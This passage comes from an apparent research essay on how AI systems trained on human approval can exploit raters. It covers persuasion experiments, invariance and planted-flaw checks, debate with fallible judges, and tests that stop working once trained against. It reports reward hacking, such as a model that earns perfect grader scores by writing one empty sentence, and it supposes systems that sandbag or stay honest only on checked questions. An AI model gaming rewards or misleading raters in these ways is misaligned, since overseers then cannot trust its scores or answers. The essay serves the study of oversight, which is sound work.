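Newer models differed greatly in the fourth experiment. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to promote a theory. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. In the third experiment, telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information cut the increase from 11.9 points to 4.6. Some of the drop came from conversations in which the model argued against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64 percent of its earlier effect, mostly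 by arranging true facts misleadingly.

People seem to judge an AI system's answers better when they see points on both sides. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), half of the system's answers were wrong. The answers people accepted were least likely to be wrong when the explanation gave points for and against, and much more likely to be wrong when it gave only supporting points. But an invariance check would not include adding the opposing points, because that changes an answer's content.

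### Why strong exploits may be rare

Advertisers, campaigners and public health agencies have looked for persuasive techniques for decades, and most of what they have found makes little difference. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, combined 1,149 studies of 30 writing choices, such as whether to use humor or tell a story. The median advantage of one version over another was a correlation of about 0.10, which means that someone who reads the better version will be more persuaded than someone who reads the worse one about 56 percent of the time.

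The advantages were also unreliable. For each choice, the researchers calculated a 95 percent prediction interval, the range in which the result of a new study would probably fall. For 28 of the 30 choices, this range included negative values, meaning that the usually better version could turn out worse. Four of the choices show the pattern:

| Choice | Average advantage | Range expected in a new study |
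|---|---|---|
| Stressing gains instead of losses | 0.016 | −0.149 to 0.180 |
| Humor instead of no humor | 0.119 | −0.300 to 0.500 |
| Strong arguments instead of weak ones | 0.190 | −0.084 to 0.437 |
| More evidence instead of less | 0.225 | 0.040 to 0.395 |

The effects were not much larger or much more consistent within particular audiences or kinds of message. If this holds for AI outputs, an optimizer may have no general trick to learn. A trick that wins approval for an answer about bus fares could fail on one about hospital funding, and a reward model trained on many topics would give it little weight.

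The psychologist Hugo Mercier explains such results by arguing that people are hard to fool. In *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021), he argues that people evolved "open vigilance". They reject a message that conflicts with what they already believe unless they trust the source or find the arguments good. Creatures that believed whatever they heard would have been easy to exploit, so they would have stopped listening or died out. Mercier concludes that people are "largely immune to mass persuasion".

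Some of the AI experiments support this view. Dalmiere and colleagues found that texts from GPT-4 changed opinions no more than neutral texts did. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, 16 percent of people moved by at least 40 points when the system argued against a theory, but only 7 percent did when it argued for one. An immediate correction also more than reversed the effect of the misleading conversation. People may also get used to a persuader. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than paid human persuaders at steering people toward both right and wrong quiz answers. But its influence weakened over repeated interactions, while the humans' did not.

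### What a search could add

The skeptical evidence is strongest against the idea that an AI system could talk anyone into anything, but exploiting raters is easier than that. A rater has agreed to read the answer, often knows little about the subject, and may have no prior belief for the answer to contradict. People's vigilance also depends on signs of expertise, good will and sound reasoning, which a system trained on approval can learn to imitate. The *Book Review* of Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday* on the blog Traditions of Conflict agrees that people resist new ideas by default but argues that Mercier underestimates self-interested manipulation and deception.

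Prior disagreement did not protect people in the political conversations either. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that their most persuasive combination would move initial opponents by 26.5 points, compared with 15.9 for people overall. Part of the difference may be that opponents have more room to move on the scale.

The review of message design has a similar limitation. O'Keefe and Hoeken emphasize that they measured differences between two versions of a message, and that both versions may be highly persuasive. They also averaged over messages that people wrote to test a general technique. An optimizer can instead write thousands of texts about one question and keep whichever scores best, even if no one can say why it works or the same approach would fail elsewhere. The wide ranges in the table suggest that some uses of humor work far better than the average, which an optimizer may be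 able to exploit. But some of that variation comes from differences in audience and topic, which a writer can't control.

The two dependable choices were giving more evidence and using a sales technique that briefly confuses the listener. The researchers found that giving more evidence worked more consistently than using stronger arguments. More evidence is often a good reason to be persuaded, but the answer with eighteen irrelevant studies exploits the same cue.

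A search finds more persuasive texts when it predicts people's reactions more accurately. Suppose the persuasiveness of 1,000 texts follows a bell curve. The text with the highest predicted score will be predicted to be about 3.2 standard deviations above average. If the predictions have a correlation of 0.3 with real persuasiveness, that text will on average be only 0.3 × 3.2 ≈ 1 standard deviation more persuasive than a typical one, a level that about one text in six reaches. With a correlation of 0.8, it will be about 2.6 standard deviations more persuasive, a level that only about one in 200 reaches. Searching with a better reward model therefore finds more of the honest work that people like, but also stronger exploits.

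A small advantage can be enough, because training adds up small differences over many outputs. Suppose exploits win 55 percent of comparisons with honest answers. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this gives them a lead of ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2 points. If developers penalize drift from the starting model with weight β, and training runs until it reaches the best possible balance, it multiplies the odds of an exploit by

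e^(lead/β).

With β = 0.05, that is e⁴ ≈ 55. Exploits would grow from 1 percent of outputs to about 36 percent. Real training usually stops before this point, and a larger β would limit the growth.

This reply is incomplete, because the same search also improves honest answers, and an exploit has to beat the best of them. That may be easy when a question is hard, since inventing support for a weak answer can take less work than finding a strong one, but on easy questions honest answers may always win.

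Training against many kinds of reader may also make persuasion more general. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models trained on a mixture of simulated readers were more persuasive on new cases than models trained only on perfectly rational readers. Some of what they learned was good practice, such as anticipating counterarguments and using weak evidence carefully. The result may not carry over to human readers.

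### A direct test

None of these experiments measured how much of an optimized text's effect on human judgment remains after an invariance check, and published studies may not have either. Researchers could run such a study with existing methods.

The researchers would start with questions that have known answers but that raters cannot easily look up. For each question, an optimizer would use equal budgets to search for the most persuasive case for a wrong answer and the most persuasive case for the right one. The researchers would also need an unoptimized case for the wrong answer as a baseline.

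Next, they would paraphrase and reorder every text, and have independent readers confirm that each version made the same claims with the same support. Fresh raters would each read one randomly chosen version and state how likely they thought its conclusion was. If the average is B for the baseline, O for the optimized original and V for a changed version, the share of the optimized effect that remains is

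(V − B) / (O − B).

For example, if the averages are 50, 60 and 58, then 80 percent of the effect remains.

The researchers must measure O on raters who took no part in the search. Luck usually contributes to the winning score in a long search, so the score would fall with new raters even if the wording stayed the same. If O came from the original raters, this drop would make a robust exploit look fragile. The test would also need many participants. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, 1,000 raters per version would give a range of about 60 to 100 percent for the 80 percent in the example.

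Returning raters need a separate comparison with three groups. After two weeks, one group would reread the same text, another would read a changed version, and the third would read a new text from the same optimizer. The first two groups would show whether a verdict lasts over time, with and without a change in wording. The third would show whether raters learn to recognize the optimizer's style, as the declining influence of Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggests they might. This matters to developers who employ the same raters for months.

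If little of the effect remained, invariance checks would be a much stronger defense than the selection argument implies, at least against that optimizer. If most of it remained, the second claim would hold for framing-robust exploits, and the third would depend on whether the misleading texts still scored higher than the optimized honest ones.

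## Tests of whether verdicts respond to merit

A verdict can also be wrong because it stays the same when it should change. Suppose a rater gives an answer about bus fares a score of 78, and a checker then replaces the answer's only relevant study with one about parking fees. If the rater still gives it 78, the score did not depend on that study's relevance. An invariance check cannot detect this because it only compares versions of equal merit.

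### Classifiers that changed too little

An ordinary adversarial example changes a classifier's answer without changing what the picture shows. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) used the term "invariance-based adversarial examples" for the reverse case, where the picture shows something new but the answer stays the same.

Jacobsen and colleagues built a classifier that could run backward, turning its internal numbers into a picture. They combined the numbers that decide the category from one photograph with all the other numbers from a second. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph, but the classifier gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 categories as the first. The classifier's error rate on ordinary photographs was 29.5 percent, about the same as other classifiers of the time. A similar attack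 worked on a standard classifier. The researchers blame the usual training method, which rewards a classifier for finding a few highly predictive features but not for using the rest.

Protecting a classifier against ordinary adversarial examples can make it less sensitive to changes that matter. One protection for classifiers of handwritten digits first turns every pixel fully black or fully white, so that slight changes in brightness rarely affect the result. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, point out that this can make a picture that people read as a one identical to another that they read as a four.

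Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied this effect in detail. Let f(x) be the classifier's label for an image x, and let O(x) be the label that people give it. An altered image x′ is an invariance-based adversarial example if

f(x′) = f(x), O(x′) ≠ O(x), and distance(x′, x) ≤ ε,

where ε limits the size of the change. Other developers had been training classifiers to give the same label to every image within ε of a known one, on the assumption that such a small change could not alter what the image showed.

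One of these classifiers came with a mathematical proof that, for 87 percent of test images, changing each pixel's brightness by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 could not make it give a wrong digit. One of the researchers edited 50 images by hand within this limit, trying to turn each digit into a different one. For 88 percent of these images, at least 70 percent of viewers agreed on a new digit. The classifier agreed with people on only 12 percent of the 50, about what one would expect if it had never changed its answer. The proof was correct, but it covered changes large enough to turn one digit into another.

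Classifiers with more protection against small changes agreed with people less often on automatically edited images that people read as a new digit. An unprotected classifier agreed with people on 51 percent of these images, while one designed to resist small changes agreed on only 8 percent. Training on rotated and shifted images, which still show the same digit, helped somewhat.

These were simple images, and nobody trains human raters in quite this way. But a developer who dismisses raters whenever their scores differ between versions could cause a similar problem. If some versions differ in merit, the developer will dismiss the raters who noticed.

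### Why no simple measure of similarity will do

Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a similarity measure good enough to solve the problem is as hard as building a perfect classifier. They call a distance measure aligned with the true labels if every image is closer to all images with its own label than to any image with a different one.

Someone with an aligned distance measure can keep one labeled example of each digit and give any new image the label of the nearest example. That label must be right, because an example of the same digit is always nearer than an example of a different one. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier can build an aligned measure by setting the distance to 0 when two images get the same label and to 1 when they don't.

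Simple measures of how much an input has changed are a poor guide to whether the change matters. Researchers replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, then added random noise to the original photograph until it had changed by the same measured amount, and the noise was invisible. Chen and colleagues note a similar problem in text, where changing two words can alter the verdict a claim deserves, while rewriting a whole paragraph may not.

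If a formula could always determine whether two answers about bus fares were equally sound, we could judge every other answer by comparing it with one sound answer and one unsound answer. Checking edits to one answer at a time is easier, because the checker only needs to be right about each edit.

### A grader that ignored rewording

AI models that grade mathematical reasoning can be consistent without being accurate. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two graders that score solutions from 0 to 1. Rephrasing a solution lowered its score by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average. Inserting a false assumption lowered it by 0.78 with one grader but by only 0.15 with the other.

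The researchers then trained a small language model to get high scores from a smaller version of the second grader. Its scores on the training problems rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while the share of problems it solved stayed at or below about 4 percent. On new problems, solutions averaged 0.246 before training and 0.641 after it. When the researchers rephrased the trained model's solutions, the average fell to 0.472. The share of the gain that survived was therefore

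(0.472 − 0.246) / (0.641 − 0.246) ≈ 57 percent.

An invariance check would have exposed less than half of the gain. Some of the rest could reflect better reasoning that still led to wrong answers, but the model's very low accuracy suggests that much of it came from something else.

The other grader looked for the first wrong step. When trained against it, the model learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This earned a perfect score because it contains no mistakes, and a paraphrase would contain none either.

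### Planting a flaw

The most direct sensitivity test is to make an answer worse while keeping its style, and see whether the score falls. Chen and colleagues trace this method to contrast sets, collections of test questions with small edits that change the correct answer. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a test suite for AI judges, includes edits that make a response clearly deserve the opposite verdict and edits that change only its layout, wording or length.

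Chen and colleagues used both kinds of edit to test seven AI judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. An edit that made a claim go too far might change "may improve performance in this basin" to "improves performance in all basins". The researchers set each judge's threshold so that it kept its verdict after at least 90 percent of harmless edits. On average, the judges kept their verdicts after 94.5 percent of harmless edits, but changed them after only 31.9 percent of the edits that made a claim go too far.

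| Edit | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier, such as "all" for "some" | 44.5% |
| Claim extended to a neighboring field | 44.5% |
| Condition removed | 37.9% |
| Intensifier added | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed | 21.0% |
| Harmless edits | 5.5% |

The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, missed 44 percent of the harmful changes. Newer models may do better, and human raters may make different mistakes.

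How often a judge changes the verdict after harmful edits is informative only alongside how often they change it after harmless ones. A judge who changes the verdict after every edit has perfect sensitivity but isn't responding to merit.

Planting a flaw can expose a rater who ignores evidence, and similar edits can expose one who ignores how many people a policy would help. These tests are worse at finding a bias that only adds points. Suppose an answer deserves 4 out of 10 but gets 8 because it carries an endorsement from the rater's party. The checker plants a flaw that lowers the answer's merit to 2, and the rater lowers the score to 6. The rater has responded correctly to the flaw but still overrates the answer by four points. The checker could find this bias by removing the endorsement, but would first have to suspect it. The checker could also remove all the answer's merit and see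 whether the rater still approves, which is closer to the counterfactual definition of an exploit.

These tests also require knowing which edits change merit. Chen and colleagues had three people label 478 edits and found that some edits that were supposed to leave merit unchanged had changed it. Their software had padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. In one early batch of 46 padded claims, most of the labelers thought that 67 percent had changed in strength.

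Planted flaws may also be easier to spot than real ones. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) examined student solutions that AI judges had badly misgraded. When 72 of these were rewritten in a standard style, the judges still badly misgraded 89 percent of them, so untidy writing was not the main problem. The students' mistakes were also much harder for a language model to predict than mistakes made by AI models. A judge that catches mistakes written by software may therefore miss the mistakes people make. Human raters could instead miss AI mistakes, because they are more familiar with how people go wrong.

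Developers can use both kinds of edit in training too. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, asked a language model which qualities matter in an answer, such as factual accuracy, then had it rewrite answers to make one quality better or worse. They trained a reward model to prefer the better version. To teach invariance, they attached pairs of answers to an unrelated question and trained the reward model to score them equally, since neither addressed the question. Paraphrases were less attractive because rewriting can accidentally change an answer's quality.

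The best version judged 87.8 percent of pairs correctly on a standard test, compared with 81.2 percent for an ordinary reward model. It also resisted most kinds of superficial change better than earlier methods. When each reward model chose the best of 32 responses, GPT-4 preferred the new model's choice 45 percent of the time and the ordinary model's choice 22 percent of the time, and the rest were ties. Invariance and sensitivity can therefore improve together if training uses the right examples. But the method relies on a language model to define quality, and any feature that the language model incorrectly counts as quality will become part of the reward.

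### Arguing for the opposite conclusion

A checker can ask the same system to argue for the opposite conclusion, with the same effort and instructions. If raters who read one case become confident that free buses would raise ridership, and raters who read the other become equally confident that they wouldn't, the checker can tell that one group is wrong without knowing which.

In their large-scale conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues randomly assigned an AI system to argue for or against each participant's theory.

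| System | Rise in belief when arguing for | Fall in belief when arguing against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o limited to accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

A simple model separates the effect of truth from the effect of the system's general persuasiveness. Suppose an argument moves people by a points whichever side it takes, plus t points if its side is true and minus t points if it is false. Nearly all the theories were false, so the fall in belief is about a + t and the rise is about a − t. Therefore

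t = (fall − rise) / 2.

For GPT-4o without safeguards, t is about −0.8 points, with a 95 percent interval of about −2.0 to 0.5. The system moved people by about 13 points on average, and truth made no detectable difference to that average.

People's impressions of the system did not help them either. When it argued for the theories, they rated its arguments as slightly stronger and said it gave them more new information. They found it about equally unbiased whichever side it took.

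Limiting GPT-4o to accurate claims raised t to about 3.2 points, because it cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds without significantly changing the fall. Among conversations where the system would have followed either instruction, the gap between the two sides was only 3.1 points, so t was about 1.5.

Truth did have an advantage in the largest changes. In the first experiment, arguing against a theory was more than twice as likely as arguing for one to move someone by at least 40 points. A training signal built on average scores would not reflect this difference, so a checker should look at the whole range of verdicts.

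Arguing against the theory also changed what people were willing to say publicly more than arguing for it did. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. Arguing against the theory cut the share who would share a post supporting it by 24 percentage points and raised the share who would post against it by 22. When Claude, Gemini and Grok argued for the theory, the share who would post in support rose by 4 to 9 points, and none of these increases was statistically significant. Asking raters what they would publicly endorse might therefore reveal more than asking what they believe. But people may also avoid posting about conspiracy theories because it looks bad, whether or not the theories are true.

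The method has several limits. On a question with good arguments on both sides, two groups who read different evidence can reasonably reach different conclusions. If only one side persuades people, it may be because they already wanted to believe it. The comparison is also fair only if the system argues equally hard for both sides. GPT-5.2 rarely supported the theories, so the experiment cannot show how persuasive it would be if it argued for them.

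### Explaining the influence and asking again

Another approach is to tell raters how an answer may have influenced them (for example, by citing a long list of irrelevant studies), then ask for a second verdict.

Some raters may lower their scores only because the explanation sounds like a warning, so the checker also needs to give the same kind of explanation after a sound answer. A useful explanation should lower the scores of exploits much more than those of sound answers.

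The fourth conspiracy experiment had a comparison like this. After the main conversation, everyone talked with a second AI system instructed to correct false claims. This reversed the effect of arguing for the theories but preserved the effect of arguing against them, so people did not simply retreat from whatever the first system had told them.

However, Costello and colleagues first warned people who had heard a case for a theory that the AI system might have used false information, and then rebutted its claims. They measured belief only after both steps, so the effect of the warning alone is unknown. It may be partial, since showing people a chatbot's instructions beforehand halved its influence in an experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr.

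This method also cannot detect an influence that the rater is happy to keep, as with the frightening answer about road deaths. And it requires someone who can explain how the influence works, so it cannot be used when a long search produces an answer that raters love for reasons nobody understands.

### Rebuttal by an opponent

An opponent who replies to an answer can point out what the rater overlooked. In the first conspiracy experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second, which used standard GPT-4o, the correction lowered belief by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below its starting level.

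These corrections had unusual advantages. The correcting system could see the whole earlier conversation, including the first system's instructions, and it spoke last. It also usually argued for the truth, and participants had just read that the first system might have misled them. The results show that a well-informed opponent can undo a misleading argument, but not that people will choose the right side when two equally skilled opponents disagree. To test that, a checker would also have to let opponents attack sound answers and compare how much support sound and unsound answers lost.

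Opponents are especially useful against answers that mislead by omission. Even in the conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theories rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. An opponent can supply the facts that such an answer leaves out, but this works only if the opponent finds them and the rater understands why they matter.

### Debate when raters are sometimes wrong

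Some AI safety researchers propose building this kind of opposition into training. Two AI systems would debate a difficult question, and a person would judge the smaller questions that decide the outcome. If people are consistently wrong about some of those questions, a debater can win by steering the debate toward them.

In 2025 Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute proposed a way to allow for such errors without knowing where they are. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, which specifies how often each kind of question comes up. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob chooses a rule that picks out at most a fraction ε of the questions in μ. Whenever the debate puts one of these questions to a person, Bob can replace the person's answer with any answer he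 likes.

Alice cannot rely on one convenient human verdict, because Bob can overrule it. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that would survive errors on any fraction ε of the questions. For instance, a case for free buses would fail if it depended entirely on the rater's opinion of one study, but might succeed if it had several separate lines of support.

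Bob's rule could be far too long to write down. Irving solves this by saving a copy of Bob at the start of the debate and asking the copy about each question separately, resetting it every time. Checkers can then test the copy on questions drawn from μ to make sure it doesn't reject too many.

The proposal depends heavily on μ. It could describe the questions that people normally answer, or the questions that trained debaters actually ask, and these may be very different. Suppose people are wrong about 1 percent of ordinary questions. If a debate used ten of these at random, the chance of at least one error would be

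1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10 percent.

But if the debaters had learned to choose questions from the bad 1 percent, all ten answers could be wrong. Irving acknowledges this problem. Developers can see which questions the debaters ask, but they still have to assume that people rarely get those questions wrong.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist, asked how anyone could measure ε by experiment when many questions have no known answers to compare with. Irving suggested two methods. One is to give some of the questions to larger, more expert teams with more time, and see how often their answers differ from the usual ones. The other is to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly.

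The first reply helps with errors that more effort would fix. It will underestimate ε if the experts share the original raters' mistakes. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, extra research made people more confident in an AI system's wrong answers. The second reply gives the largest error rate at which the system is still useful, but the true rate could be higher.

Another difficulty is that 1 percent of all questions could easily include every question about bus fares in one city. If Bob knows the topic before he chooses his rule, he might be able to overrule every human answer that matters, and Alice would lose even when she was right.

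### Mixing in questions with known answers

Checkers can also mix in questions whose answers they know and count how often raters approve a wrong answer. Unlike an invariance check, this detects errors that all the raters make in every wording.

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) reports a similar test of AI judges that check edits to texts. The researchers took edits that two judges had already accepted and planted one known error in each. When the error reversed an opinion, changed someone's occupation or garbled the text, each judge accepted the edit at most 10 percent of the time. When it changed a minor fact, they accepted the edit 52 to 88 percent of the time. The judges' instructions allowed minor changes in meaning, so many of these acceptances were not failures. But planting only obvious errors would have revealed little about how the judges treat small ones.

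Measuring a low error rate takes many questions. If a rater judges 100 wrong answers and rejects them all, the true rate of mistaken approvals could still be about 3 percent, since a rater with that rate would reject all 100 about 5 percent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a rate above 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence takes about 3,000 wrong answers, all rejected.

Even then, the result applies only to answers like those tested. A rater may reject every wrong answer that a person wrote for the test and still approve wrong answers that an optimizer found. The checker should therefore have the same optimizer write the wrong answers, with the same incentive to win approval. Matching the questions is harder. Questions with known answers tend to be about settled facts, whereas developers most need human judgment on questions that nobody has settled. A reasonable compromise is to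 use questions that experts have answered but whose answers raters cannot look up.

### When the tests become targets

Developers will be tempted to train against any test that works, and the test may then stop working, as happened with some consistency checks. If training penalizes a system whenever raters notice planted flaws, the system may learn to avoid those flaws and keep others. A system whose answers regularly face an opponent may learn to make claims that take too long to refute. A system that can recognize questions with known answers may be honest only on those. A system rewarded for being less persuasive on the false side may learn to argue badly on purpose for whichever side the developer considers false.

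Checkers can slow this down by keeping some tests out of training and changing them often. But if developers keep choosing the version of a system that does best on the hidden tests, they are still optimizing for those tests.

All these tests also need some knowledge of merit that does not come from the verdicts they test. Someone has to know that a planted flaw is a flaw, that a rebuttal is fair, or that a supposedly known answer is correct. Asking another rater or an AI model does not solve the problem, because that judge may have the same weakness.

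The knowledge can be partial, however. A checker who reverses a figure in a sound answer knows that the new version is worse, even without knowing how good the original was. Passenger counts from a city that has already abolished fares do not depend on anyone's opinion of an argument about fares. Such knowledge is easiest to get for small steps and for questions that events will settle, and hardest for long arguments about matters that nobody can check.
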